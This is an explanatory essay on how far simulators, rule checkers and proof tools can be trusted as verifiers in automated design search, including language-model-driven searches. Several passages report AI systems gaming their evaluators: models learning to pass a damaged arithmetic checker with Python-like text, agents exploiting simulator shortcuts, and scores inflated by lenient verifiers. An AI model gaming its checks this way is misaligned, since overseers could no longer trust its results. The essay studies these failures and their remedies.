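# How reliable simulators and rule checkers are as verifiers in automated design search

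## How an automated verifier steers a design search

In automated design search, a computer program produces and compares many candidate designs for the same task. Engineers apply it to mechanical parts, antennas, processor components, chip layouts and algorithms, where candidates are easy to generate and too numerous for a person to judge one by one. A second program, the verifier, scores, accepts or rejects each candidate. It may be a physics simulator, a checker of written rules, a model fitted to data or a proof tool. How far anyone can rely on the winning design depends on the verifier's errors and how they affect the search.

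### The search loop

A search repeats four steps. A generator proposes a design, the verifier returns a number or a pass/fail verdict, a selection rule keeps the best candidates, and these shape the next proposals. *MILP-Evo* (2026), which applies the method to optimisation software, describes the common pattern as separating proposal from evaluation, with the evaluator supplying the selection pressure.

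Generators differ in how they use the verifier's output. An evolutionary algorithm randomly changes the designs it has kept, or combines parts of two of them, and needs only a ranking. A gradient optimiser starts from one design, uses the verifier to calculate how the score would respond to a small change in each dimension, and moves every dimension a little in the direction that improves the score. Errors in that calculation can mislead it even where the score is nearly right. A language model receives earlier designs, usually as program code, together with their scores, and writes a new version. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, pairs language models with what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls a fitness function, a deterministic piece of code that runs each program and scores it.

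*Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) builds the loop for parts of a processor, including the prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data before the processor needs it. An engineer supplies a starting design, written guidance, a simulator, a model of hardware cost, limits on area and power, and recorded workloads, all of which stay fixed for the run. In each round, the framework picks a parent design and gives the language model that design's code and score, along with feedback from earlier attempts. The language model returns altered code. A validity check rejects code that will not run, and the hardware model rejects oversized designs before they take up simulation time. Rejected designs receive a negative score and a diagnosis, which steer later proposals away from them. The simulator runs the remaining designs on the recorded workloads, and an evaluator combines the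 measurements, such as instructions completed per clock cycle, into one score.

After the last round, the framework tests the top design on workloads not used in the search. This guards against a design that suits only the training workloads, but not against a fault in the simulator, since the same simulator produces the final figures.

*AdaEva* (2026) states the selection rule formally. Let Π be the current population of M designs and O the new offspring. The search pools the two sets, scores each design h by its average result over a set S of test problems,

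ĝ(h) = (1/|S|) Σ f(h; x), summed over every x in S,

and copies the M best designs into the next population. The true quality of h appears nowhere in this rule. Only f enters it, and f is whatever the verifier reports.

### Why one fault can redirect the search

In an invented example, an engineer wants to lighten a 500 g bracket that holds a pump to a wall. No bracket under 300 g can do the job, but the engineer does not know this. In each round, the generator proposes 100 shapes, a simulator rejects those whose peak stress exceeds a limit, and the search keeps the ten lightest that pass. The simulator's only fault is that it passes brackets with ribs thinner than 2 mm that would fail in service.

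An engineer who simulated a single bracket would probably never encounter the fault, and at worst would get one wrong result. In the search, one of the first 100 candidates has a 1.5 mm rib. It weighs 280 g and the fault lets it pass, so it ranks first. Its offspring inherit the thin rib, and some of them weigh 260 g. After a few rounds, the sound 320 g bracket has dropped out and all ten parents have thin ribs, so the fault now influences every new proposal.

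Real systems can spread a wrong score in the same way. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a program database that ranks designs by score or diversity, deletes some when it is full, and resamples high scorers as parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gives the number of cycles as hundreds to thousands. It also adds a step before programs enter the database, in which a second agent rejects those that exploit the evaluator.

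### What a pass establishes

A simulator computes how a design would behave from a model of the physics or of the machine. A design passes if the model, with the chosen inputs and numerical method, predicts acceptable behaviour, but the real part may behave differently. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives three reasons why every model is wrong to some degree: its formulation relies on assumptions and approximations, its input data are approximate or even impossible to measure, and its numerical solution adds errors.

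Rule checkers test a design against a written list of conditions. For a chip, the list includes minimum widths and spacings for the shapes in the layout. A pass shows only that the design meets the listed conditions as the program encodes them.

When simulators are slow, a search can use surrogates, which are fast models fitted to data that predict what a simulator or an experiment would report. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenAI for Systems* that a single data point in processor design can require a cycle-by-cycle simulation or a physical measurement. When a surrogate passes a candidate, it predicts that the candidate would also pass the slower test. That prediction is most reliable for candidates that resemble the data the surrogate was fitted to. A search for new designs tends to move away from that data, and Tschand and colleagues report that many learned models perform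 poorly there.

Formal proof tools such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from its premises in every case the statement covers. Someone must still translate the intended requirement into the formal statement, and the tool cannot check whether that translation is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, ranging from vacuous statements to unprovable ones.

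Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, ranked verification methods by soundness and resistance to gaming. They put proof tools at the top, then executable tests, then simulators and physical experiments, with learned verifiers further down. The ranking helps compare what a pass can guarantee in principle, but it doesn't show how well a particular simulator predicts a given part's behavior.

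### False passes and false rejections

A verifier makes a false pass when it accepts a bad design or scores it too highly, and a false rejection when it rejects a good design or scores it too low. The 280 g bracket is a false pass, and it spreads because selection favors it.

Suppose instead that the simulator overstates the stress where the bars of a lattice meet, so it rejects a sound 300 g lattice bracket. The search turns to solid shapes and ends with a 330 g bracket that holds the pump but is heavier than necessary. This error is hard to notice because engineers seldom examine rejected designs. If the verifier rejected nearly everything near the starting design, the search would have no scores to guide it and might stop finding better designs.

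Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of language models trained with automatic checkers. When rule-based checkers of mathematical answers accepted an answer, they were right at least 99% of the time, but on average they recognised only 86 to 93% of the correct answers. Software tests tended to accept wrong solutions instead. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, an attacker who could try repeatedly found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

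It also matters whether a verifier's errors are random or repeatable. If they are random, with false-pass rate p and false-rejection rate q, a good design passes with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability p. The difference, 1 − p − q, is the signal left for the search. If p is 10% and q is 20%, the difference is 0.7, and the search learns more slowly but in the same direction. A deterministic simulator, however, gives the same wrong answer every time it tests the same design, and often a similar one for similar designs, so a search can learn to produce the feature that triggers the error.

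Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training language models on decimal sums with a deliberately damaged checker and measuring their true performance with an exact one. When the damaged checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models dropped the format and eventually reached a similar final score. When it accepted wrong answers close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and improvement stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", few wrong answers passed at first, but the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

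The numbers come from model training on arithmetic, so they do not apply to the design of brackets or chips. The mechanism is similar, though, because a design search also reinforces whatever scores well.

False passes may not always do more harm than false rejections. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, a task whose true score they could compute exactly. With one over-generous verifier, the measured score was 0.940 at the end of training, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. For the same amount of misranking, over-generous verifiers did more harm than harsh ones, though the size of the difference remained uncertain when the researchers repeated the work. They also cite an experiment with random errors in which false rejections did more damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable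 yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how rigid rules in mathematics training can mark many valid answers wrong and deprive the learner of signal. The results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) do not establish that false passes are intrinsically worse either. For design search, the safer conclusion is that a false pass is most dangerous when it scores above every sound design and the generator can reproduce its cause.

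### Three faults behind the same false pass

The thin-ribbed bracket could have passed for quite different reasons.

A program error is a mistake in the code. For example, the equations may be right, but the program skips any element thinner than 2 mm when finding the peak stress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes comparable weaknesses in evaluators used with AlphaEvolve, where candidates returned an unexpected type of data and got a high score without solving the problem.

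A modelling error is a difference between the simulator and reality that arises because the simulator omits some physics, simplifies it or uses wrong parameters. Here the code implements its equations correctly, but the equations omit buckling, the sideways bowing of a thin part under compression, so the rib gives way at a load that the simulator reports as safe.

A specification gap is a requirement that the designer has but the verifier does not test. For example, a simulator may correctly predict that a bracket will hold a pump's weight. But the pump also vibrates, and the bracket must last ten years. Without a fatigue test, the verifier could accept a bracket that fails sooner.

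Kypriotis and colleagues limit area and power to close a gap in the specification, since the search could otherwise gain speed simply by adding hardware. Chip placement programs can have a similar gap. They often score a placement by half-perimeter wirelength, a quick estimate of wire length based on the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points. Tschand and colleagues note that this estimate omits congestion, signal timing and the integrity of the power supply. A layout can therefore score well and still be poor in these respects.

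### Verification and validation

Engineers use the word "verification" in a narrower sense. *Verification and Validation*, from the international engineering simulation association NAFEMS, sums up verification as the question "did we solve the equations right?" and validation as "did we solve the right equations?" *What is Verification and Validation?*, from NAFEMS and ASME, summarizes verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics.

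ASME divides verification into two activities. Code verification checks that the code implements the mathematical model correctly by comparing its output with a known solution on successively finer grids. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result whose exact value is unknown, commonly by repeating the calculation with finer meshes or shorter time steps. Part of that error is discretisation error, which comes from solving continuous equations in finite pieces. A coarse mesh can smooth out the stress peak at an inside corner of the bracket even when the code and the physical model are both correct.

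Validation compares the simulator with measurements. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a domain of validation as the region of inputs for which the simulator's responses compare favourably with reference data or knowledge. A search can leave that region without the score indicating it.

Code verification can expose program errors, and validation can expose modelling errors. Both can miss a specification gap, in which the simulator accurately computes one quantity but the designer needs another. ASME addresses part of this problem under "context of use", which relates a model's accuracy and applicability to the requirements of its intended use.

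Even engineers don't all use "verification" and "validation" in the same way. NASA defines verification as compliance with a simulation's requirements and specifications, and ASME warns that systems engineers mean something different by both words. Here, "verifier" is used more broadly to mean any program that scores, accepts or rejects candidate designs without a person judging each one. A program can be a verifier in this sense even if nobody has verified or validated it in the engineers' sense.

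### Three views of the verifier

One view is that deterministic engineering tools are sufficient verifiers for a search. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) argues this for computer systems, where testing is robust and takes few resources, but concedes that faithful simulators that use few resources are hard to build. A second view is that a search will find and favour a verifier's errors. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) observes that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the test harness measures. A third view, consistent with NASA's standard, is that a verifier should be trusted only for a stated use and within a validated range. The disagreement is over whether simulator errors are large enough to change which design wins, what rule checkers leave untested, whether more search makes the errors worse, whether engineers can catch them before building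 anything, and how the winning designs perform once built.

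## The case that deterministic engineering tools are a sufficient anchor

People who trust engineering tools to steer a search accept that a language model may well propose a bracket that snaps or a circuit that runs too slowly. They argue that this does little harm if a deterministic tool, one that always gives the same output for the same input, tests every proposal and the model cannot alter the result. They add that engineers already rely on these tools when they send designs to be manufactured.

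### A score that text cannot influence

A language model that grades designs may respond to how convincing a description sounds, whereas a solver works only from quantities such as dimensions, materials and loads. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) builds on this difference in an environment where language models design instruments that steer beams of neutrons. The model places components using 22 software tools. The McStas simulator then traces neutrons through the instrument and calculates what each detector would record. No language model judges the design, and Ding and Do write that their reward "cannot hallucinate, because it is a ray trace".

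The environment first checks that the parameters lie within their bounds, then that a short simulation finishes, and then that the full simulation sends at least 500 events to the graded detector. If these checks pass, it compares the beam with the target. It gives no credit for a well-written justification. The ray trace rules out invented measurements but not every undeserved score, because Ding and Do found nine ways to score without designing anything.

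In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) measured how much a solver helps language models design load-bearing parts. The solver uses finite-element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. It then calculates a safety factor by dividing the stress at which the material yields by the highest stress in the part. A design is valid only if it passes every geometric and physical check, and the models can read the results but not change them. With the solver's feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) had a safety factor in the target range of 2 to 5. With feedback based only on the part's appearance, 6 of 27 (22.2%) did, and at least half of each model's designs had a safety factor above 5.

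The same solver guided the designs and measured their success, so the experiment shows that language models can use a solver's numbers to reach a target that the solver defines. Only load tests on finished parts could show how many of the 49 would have that margin in use.

### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatable results help a search because an engineer can reproduce a suspicious result and trace its cause. In *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, Hertz (2026) contrasts language models, which learn to produce plausible output, with sign-off tools, which run the final checks a chip layout must pass before manufacture. Sign-off tools analyse an existing design using device physics and process data, and they return the same answer on every run.

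That answer can still be wrong. Let y(d) be the real performance of a design d and b(d) the tool's error on that design. The tool reports

s(d) = y(d) + b(d).

Averaging many runs would shrink a random error, but a deterministic tool's average over a thousand runs is as wrong as its first result.

A search mainly needs to know which of two designs is better, and here an imperfect tool can do well:

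s(d₁) − s(d₂) = [y(d₁) − y(d₂)] + [b(d₁) − b(d₂)].

If a simulator overstates the strength of two brackets by 10 units each, the errors cancel and the ranking is correct. This is a good reason to trust an imperfect simulator when it compares similar designs. The errors don't cancel if only one bracket has a thin rib that the simulator misjudges.

Some tools give repeatable results only because their users fix the random numbers. McStas chooses neutron paths at random, and Ding and Do grade each task with the same seed, the number that determines those choices. A model therefore cannot get a better score by luck when it resubmits the starting design. But the score still includes the error from tracing one particular sample of neutrons.

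Errors in a tool's input data are just as repeatable. Chip designers build circuits from small ready-made logic circuits called standard cells. Liberty files list each cell's delay, power and noise, as simulated under many combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. A timing analyser uses the listed delays to check that signals arrive within the clock cycle. Hertz points out that the analyser treats these entries as correct, so a bad one can make it approve a chip that will miss its timing.

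Suppose a signal must cross ten identical cells within 1,000 picoseconds. The file lists 95 picoseconds per cell, but the true delay is 105. The analyser calculates 950 and passes the path on every run, although the real signal takes 1,050.

### When checking is cheaper than inventing

These tools also let a search test far more ideas than a person could. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) observes that some answers, such as a completed sudoku, take much less work to check than to find. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Five properties matter: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and scores can rank solutions by degree.

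Wei adds that preparation can speed up checking. Once someone has written good test cases for a programming problem, anyone can check a new solution quickly. Similarly, a simulator's developers do the hard work once, and each later check takes little time. In NeutronGym, a compiled simulation takes a median of 33 milliseconds.

One of Wei's examples is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. A program can check the geometry directly, so the score is the quality of the solution. For a metal bracket, the program checks a prediction of how the metal will behave, and a fast check may track the bracket's real quality poorly. Keles, a blogger whose writing Wei recommends, later added another qualification to the general idea, that what a machine checks depends on which facts a person chose to test.

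*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to computer systems. To test a new scheduler, researchers can install it, run representative workloads and measure the response times. They can also easily confirm that a load balancer has scheduled every task. Each of the paper's case studies took a few hours and cost no more than several tens of dollars. One search found a load-balancing algorithm that ran five times as fast as the best known alternative.

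A verifier that runs the real system doesn't have to model physics or machine behaviour, although the chosen workloads may still be unrepresentative. In most cases, however, Cheng and colleagues' method uses a simulator, because the code of a real system is often too large for a language model to take in and a simulator can run orders of magnitude faster. The argument then depends on how closely the simulator represents the real system.

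Checking is also slow in much of engineering. Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, puts verification at up to 70% of design time. According to NVIDIA, simulation and verification can occupy semiconductor and industrial engineering teams for days or weeks. *Barbarians at the Gate* reports cheap searches for computer systems, but *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) warns that tests across many workloads and failure conditions can make a campaign on data systems take weeks. These delays push a search towards quicker, less faithful checks for most candidates.

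### Tools that already decide what gets made

Siemens and NVIDIA announced a workflow in July 2026 that puts this view into practice. Siemens' Fuse EDA (electronic design automation) AI Agent takes an assignment from an engineer, plans the work, runs the design tools and submits its decisions to physics-based engines. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) claims that these engines "define the ground truth" and check every decision "before the next step begins". In its example, an engineer tells the agent to characterise a set of cell libraries and fix any problems without help, then leaves it to work overnight. The Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen notes that a company can still require a person's approval before the agent continues.

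Siemens claims that the workflow characterises libraries more than ten times faster and cuts the cost of running the language model by a factor of five to ten. These are vendor figures, and Siemens does not report how often wrong results pass. In its article, Siemens describes the agents as running in production, but in its press release it says the expanded capabilities will come in future releases.

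The overnight job also produces the Liberty files that timing analysers later use as ground truth. If the transistor data behind the cell simulations are wrong, the agent's files can match the engine's results even though both are wrong.

Sign-off nevertheless gives the view its strongest practical support. Companies already commit to expensive production runs based on these tools' results, so an AI-generated chip that passes has met the same standard as a human design. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, adds that human designs have faults too, citing the Intel Pentium's division error, which reached customers despite extensive testing.

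When two designs meet the same standard, the one from the source that produces more faulty designs is less likely to be sound. Suppose a tool passes every sound design and one in ten faulty ones. If experienced engineers submit 1,000 designs and 900 are sound, the tool passes those 900 and 10 faulty ones, so 99% of the designs that pass are sound. If a generator submits 1,000 designs and only 100 are sound, the tool passes those 100 and 90 faulty ones, so 53% of the designs that pass are sound.

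The tool's error rate may also differ for generated designs, because engineers have learned what it catches mainly from human designs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that designers often leave constraints unstated because people follow them through common sense, whereas an AI agent is bound only by what the program implements. In *ArchAgent* (2026), a search for better processor caches took any shortcut the simulator allowed, "unlike a human researcher acting in good faith". ArchAgent's developers call for more accurate simulators that are closer to the hardware. A tool's record on ordinary chips is still useful evidence about a generated chip that resembles them, but weaker evidence about an unfamiliar one.

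### Later tests as a safeguard

Defenders reply that no single tool has to catch everything. Sankaralingam, of NVIDIA Research, proposes testing new processor designs in six tiers of increasing fidelity, numbered 0 to 5.

| Tier | Test | Candidates in a typical week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reasoning from first principles, such as whether a design violates causality | 10,000 enter and 2,000 survive |
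| 1 | Criticism by language models in several expert roles | 500 pass |
| 2 | Equations that predict performance | 100 tested |
| 3 | A simulator that a coding agent writes for the proposed design | 20 tested |
| 4 | Established processor simulators such as ChampSim and gem5 | 5 tested |
| 5 | Circuit synthesis and a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, if warranted | 1–2 advance toward deployment |

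Sankaralingam considers the last tier often unnecessary. He writes that the field broadly accepts cycle-accurate simulation, which models a processor one clock cycle at a time, as sufficient validation for digital logic "within established paradigms". This acceptance is evidence of the field's custom more than of the simulators' accuracy. The restriction to established paradigms also matters, because he wants the search to find structures that human architects have overlooked, and some of these may lie outside those paradigms.

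Deterministic tools make only some of the decisions in this sequence. Tiers 0 and 1 remove 9,500 of the 10,000 candidates before any performance model runs. The tier 2 equations had an R² of 0.895 when compared with production hardware, so their typical error is about a third of the spread in performance among the measured cases (√0.105 ≈ 0.32). That is accurate enough to discard poor designs but perhaps not to choose among close competitors. The tier 3 simulators may be deterministic, but a coding agent has just written them, so they have no track record on earlier designs.

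Even so, several tests can be far better than one if they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, the tool passed 100 sound designs and 90 faulty ones. A second test that independently passes one faulty design in ten would leave nine faulty designs, and a third like it would leave about one. But if all 90 passed because of the same wrong entry in a Liberty file, and every later test reads that file, all 90 would pass again.

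Sankaralingam accepts that an inaccurate simulator can make a search optimise the wrong objective. He answers that prototypes on reprogrammable chips, run with real workloads, would expose functional, timing, power and heat problems before manufacture. This answer relies heavily on prototyping, a tier he elsewhere calls often unnecessary. A prototype also runs the design's logic on different circuitry, so it can't directly measure the finished chip's timing or heat.

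Sankaralingam's main safeguard is to measure chips in use, compare the results with the predictions and correct the models. The anchor then consists of the deterministic tools and measurements of built hardware, rather than the tools alone. For first-generation designs, which have no such measurements, he recommends aiming for twice the existing performance, so that 1.5 times would still count as success, and keeping the decision to manufacture under human oversight.

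## The case that search will find and favour a verifier's errors

People who hold the second view accept that engineering tools have a long record of reliability, but they argue that this record comes from use by engineers, who would doubt a simulator that reported a paper-thin rib as safe. A search would keep the rib because it has only the score to go by.

A design's score is s(d) = y(d) + b(d), so a search can raise it by improving the real performance y or by increasing the error b. The search therefore favours designs for which b is large and positive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. It notes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted.

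Years of ordinary use may never reach these regions. In one account, a search for high scores in the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing the game, which then kept awarding points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even after decades of play, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug. Engineers met the same problem in their own software.

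### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

Topology optimisation searches for the best layout of material in a part. The program divides the available space into small cells and decides which to fill, usually to make the part as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. Finite-element analysis provides the score. In some regions of the resulting designs, solid and empty cells alternated in a checkerboard pattern. Researchers at first believed these patterns were some sort of optimal microstructure, according to Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998). Later work traced them to an error in the calculated stiffness.

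The error comes from the simplest square element, which has a node at each corner. The program calculates movement only at the nodes and interpolates between them. Two solid cells that touch at a corner share a node, so in the model they can pass a force to each other. In metal, two squares that touch only at a point have no width of material to carry that force. If a checkerboard is stretched evenly in the model, symmetry makes every node move as it would in a solid sheet. Each solid cell then carries its full load, so the calculated stiffness of the half-solid pattern is half that of a solid sheet.

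The usual scoring rule strongly favours checkerboards. To avoid a yes-or-no choice for every cell, many programs let a cell have a density ρ between 0 and 1 and give it ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid material. When p is above 1, intermediate densities provide less stiffness for the material they use, which pushes cells towards solid or empty. With p = 3, a sheet of density one half has an eighth of the solid stiffness, while the calculated stiffness of a checkerboard using the same amount of material is half that of solid, four times as much. Díaz and Sigmund compared checkerboards with evenly spread material in 1995 and concluded that the pattern's stiffness was artificially high. The optimiser can produce a checkerboard without anyone proposing one, because it moves material to wherever the calculated stiffness improves.

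One remedy is to use elements with eight or nine nodes, which can deform in more ways. They mostly prevent checkerboards, but they take much more computing time. Where the program penalises intermediate densities, they work only if the penalty exponent p is small enough. In one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite, the limit was 2.29.

Another remedy is a filter. At each step the optimiser calculates how the score would respond to a little more material in each cell, and the filter replaces that figure with a weighted average over the cell and its eight neighbours. A solid cell and the empty one beside it then get similar values, so the alternation dies out. The filter removes checkerboards very effectively by keeping the search away from designs that would benefit from the error, but the elements still overstate a checkerboard's stiffness. Sigmund and Petersson called the filter purely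 heuristic in 1998. In *Filters*, Bourdin describes a version from 2001 that applies the filter inside the equilibrium equation. He could prove that solutions exist for this version and that finer meshes converge on them.

### An airfoil for a single flying condition

A search can also produce a poor design when the solver is right. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) started from an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He used an optimiser to minimise its drag at one lift coefficient, a measure of lift adjusted for speed and wing area. The first attempt gave an airfoil too thin to build. After several tries, he settled on constraints that fixed the thickness at two points, the angles of both edges and the wing's tendency to pitch.

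With 40 free shape parameters, the optimiser cut the calculated drag by 13% at the chosen lift coefficient. Drela then calculated the drag at lift coefficients on either side and found almost no benefit. Giving the optimiser more freedom narrowed the useful range further, and in practice the optimised airfoil was considerably worse than the original.

The cause was a small bump that the optimiser had added to the wing's surface. On a slow wing, the smooth flow near the surface can separate, turn turbulent and reattach further back, leaving a pocket of stagnant air called a separation bubble. Reattachment mixes the air and adds drag. The bump was just high enough to fill the bubble, but the bubble moves as the lift changes. At lower lift, the flow separated from the bump itself and formed a bigger bubble. At higher lift, the turbulent region spread forward quickly, and the wing soon stalled.

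Drela next scored the airfoil at two lift coefficients and got two bumps, then at six and got six. He blamed how he had posed the problem, because the optimiser had given "the demonstrably correct answer" to it. The aircraft needed low drag over a range of conditions, but the score covered only a few of them, which is a specification gap. All the drag figures for the new shapes are calculated, so the 13% is a prediction, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact size.

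As a remedy, Drela proposes increasing the number of conditions tested in proportion to the number of design parameters, because each added parameter lets the optimiser shape finer details. Doubling the number of parameters would then roughly double the number of conditions to simulate for each candidate. Restricting the shape instead would avoid this extra computation but could exclude the best designs.

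The weakness predates 1998. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes an earlier search that minimised drag at the design speed while limiting it at a second speed. The weakness also occurs outside wing design. In *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), an agent roughly doubled a processor's clock speed on an open 130-nanometre manufacturing process, but only its first change also helped on a commercial 16-nanometre process.

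### Creatures that gained energy from the simulator

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and controlled by small neural networks. When he selected them for swimming, some moved faster than real physics would allow. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step.

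The simplest moving system, a weight on a spring, shows how such a method creates energy. If the weight oscillates at rate ω (in radians per second) and the time step is h, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + (ωh)².

For a slow movement with ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps, too little to notice. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows to about 2.7 times its initial value over the same number of steps. Sims's simulator likewise worked well for ordinary motion, but the winning creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained energy from the simulator's error.

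Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that automatically used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, because it estimated them to be less stable. Selection favoured robots with only a few cells. During the longer steps used for these robots, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with an upward force, and the robots vibrated rapidly across the floor. Because the design controlled how accurately the simulator tested it, a test of the simulator on larger robots would have missed the fault.

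Feldt's 1997 search is closer to ordinary engineering. He evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, and the score rewarded low forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Almost at once, the search returned controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that nothing was under stress and gave full marks to a design that would have destroyed the aircraft.

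### Errors of the solver and errors of the question

One way to separate these cases is to imagine rerunning each search with a perfect solver. The checkerboards, twitching swimmers and crushing brakes would disappear, because their scores came from solver errors, such as program, modelling or discretisation errors. Drela's bumps would remain if they really do reduce drag at the chosen condition.

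Sims also met an error in the choice of what to measure. He scored creatures that were meant to walk by their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. The simulator calculated the fall correctly. Similarly, in a lens-design problem that Lehman and colleagues describe, an evolved solution beat the best published ones by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

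The two kinds of error need different checks. Drela exposed his airfoil's weakness with the same solver, by running it at other lift coefficients. An engineer who tests a checkerboard again with the same elements will get the same wrong stiffness. To expose the error, the engineer needs another type of element, several elements within each cell, or a load test on a real part.

A more accurate solver can even worsen an error in how the problem is posed. Sigmund and Petersson show a beam optimised first with 600 elements and then with 5,400. The finer mesh produced a much more detailed structure, because dividing the same material among more holes and thinner bars generally makes the structure stiffer, and the problem set no minimum thickness. A filter with a fixed physical radius suppresses both the ever-thinner bars and the checkerboards, although only the checkerboards come from the solver.

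Some failures are harder to class as either a badly specified score or a modelling error. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using what Lehman and colleagues call a "well-vetted" model of the forces between them. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had not covered that case. Lehman and colleagues class this as a badly specified score, but it is also a modelling error, because a correct energy model would have ruled the arrangement out. The physicists had presumably checked their model on arrangements they considered possible.

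### The objection that engineers repaired each fault

Defenders of engineering tools can point out that most of these cases ended well. After Sims corrected his simulator, creatures evolved that moved in physically possible ways. Topology optimisation was already used on many industrial problems by 1998. Drela optimised a second airfoil, meant for faster flight, at four speeds and judged the result an attractive improvement despite its small bumps. Defenders can therefore argue that search is a good way to find bugs and that each exploit leads to a better verifier. Feldt's braking controllers helped to inspire later work that uses evolutionary search to test software.

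Some strange results are valid solutions, not exploits. Babak Hodjat's system once evolved a solution to a logic problem that used what seemed like too few rules to work. His team suspected a scoring fault, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. An engineer who rejected designs just because they looked odd would lose some good ones.

The collection cannot show how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose the cases from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", and nobody counted the searches that ran without trouble. The cases show that a search can exploit a respected tool, and how, but not how often this happens with commercial structural software or chip sign-off.

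Supporters of the second view reply that every repair came after someone had noticed the fault. Feldt grew suspicious because a hard problem had become too easy. Drela calculated the drag at conditions his score had ignored. Researchers saw the checkerboards and still mistook them for a discovery. Sigmund and Petersson also warned that many commercial programs automatically smoothed the output picture, which hid the pattern without fixing the underlying problem. Any collection of known faults would leave out those that nobody noticed.

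Repairs can also be incomplete. When the physicists corrected the carbon model, the next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. *High order multi resolution topology optimization* describes overestimated stiffness in a newer family of methods, which again needs a filter. The engineering software company SIMULIA now warns its users about checkerboards and, in *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, says that one such result "is not a valid design". For sizing optimisation, which adjusts dimensions such as thickness, SIMULIA applies no filter unless the user specifies a radius. Although engineers have understood the fault since the 1990s, protection in sizing optimisation still depends on the user knowing about it.

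Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look for ways a search could exploit their set-up, and to watch their simulated solutions regularly. Watching works best when the exploit looks absurd. A robot that vibrates across the floor is easy to spot on video, but a bracket with a 1.5 mm rib looks much like one with a 2 mm rib.

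## The case that a verifier is reliable only for a stated use and range

Engineers who specialise in validation hold that a simulator can be adequate only for a stated use, within a stated range of designs and conditions. Before trusting a structural simulator to judge a bracket with a 1.5 mm rib, they would want to know whether anyone has compared it with load tests on ribs that thin, and whether its error there is small enough for the decision. The simulator's long record in engineering isn't enough to establish this, and neither are other simulators' failures.

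ASME and NASA have built this view into their standards. ASME (2026) publishes separate standards for solid mechanics, for fluid flow and heat transfer, and for medical devices, among other fields. For medical devices, it recommends that the evidence for a simulator match how heavily people rely on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. By that rule, a simulator may be good enough to choose ten brackets for load testing but not to approve an untested bracket for use above a walkway.

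NASA requires a record of a simulator's intended use. When development ends, engineers also record its permissible uses, which depend on its assumptions and the tests it has passed. Anyone who later wants to use the simulator must compare the proposed use with the permissible uses. If engineers validated it for a bracket's strength under a steady load, they would need new evidence before using it to predict how long the bracket lasts under vibration.

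### Testing the code and the mesh

The procedure starts with code verification, which compares the code's output with a known solution. Few realistic problems have one, so engineers also choose a solution, calculate the loads that would produce it and run the code with those loads. As the mesh gets finer, the output should approach the chosen solution at the theoretical rate.

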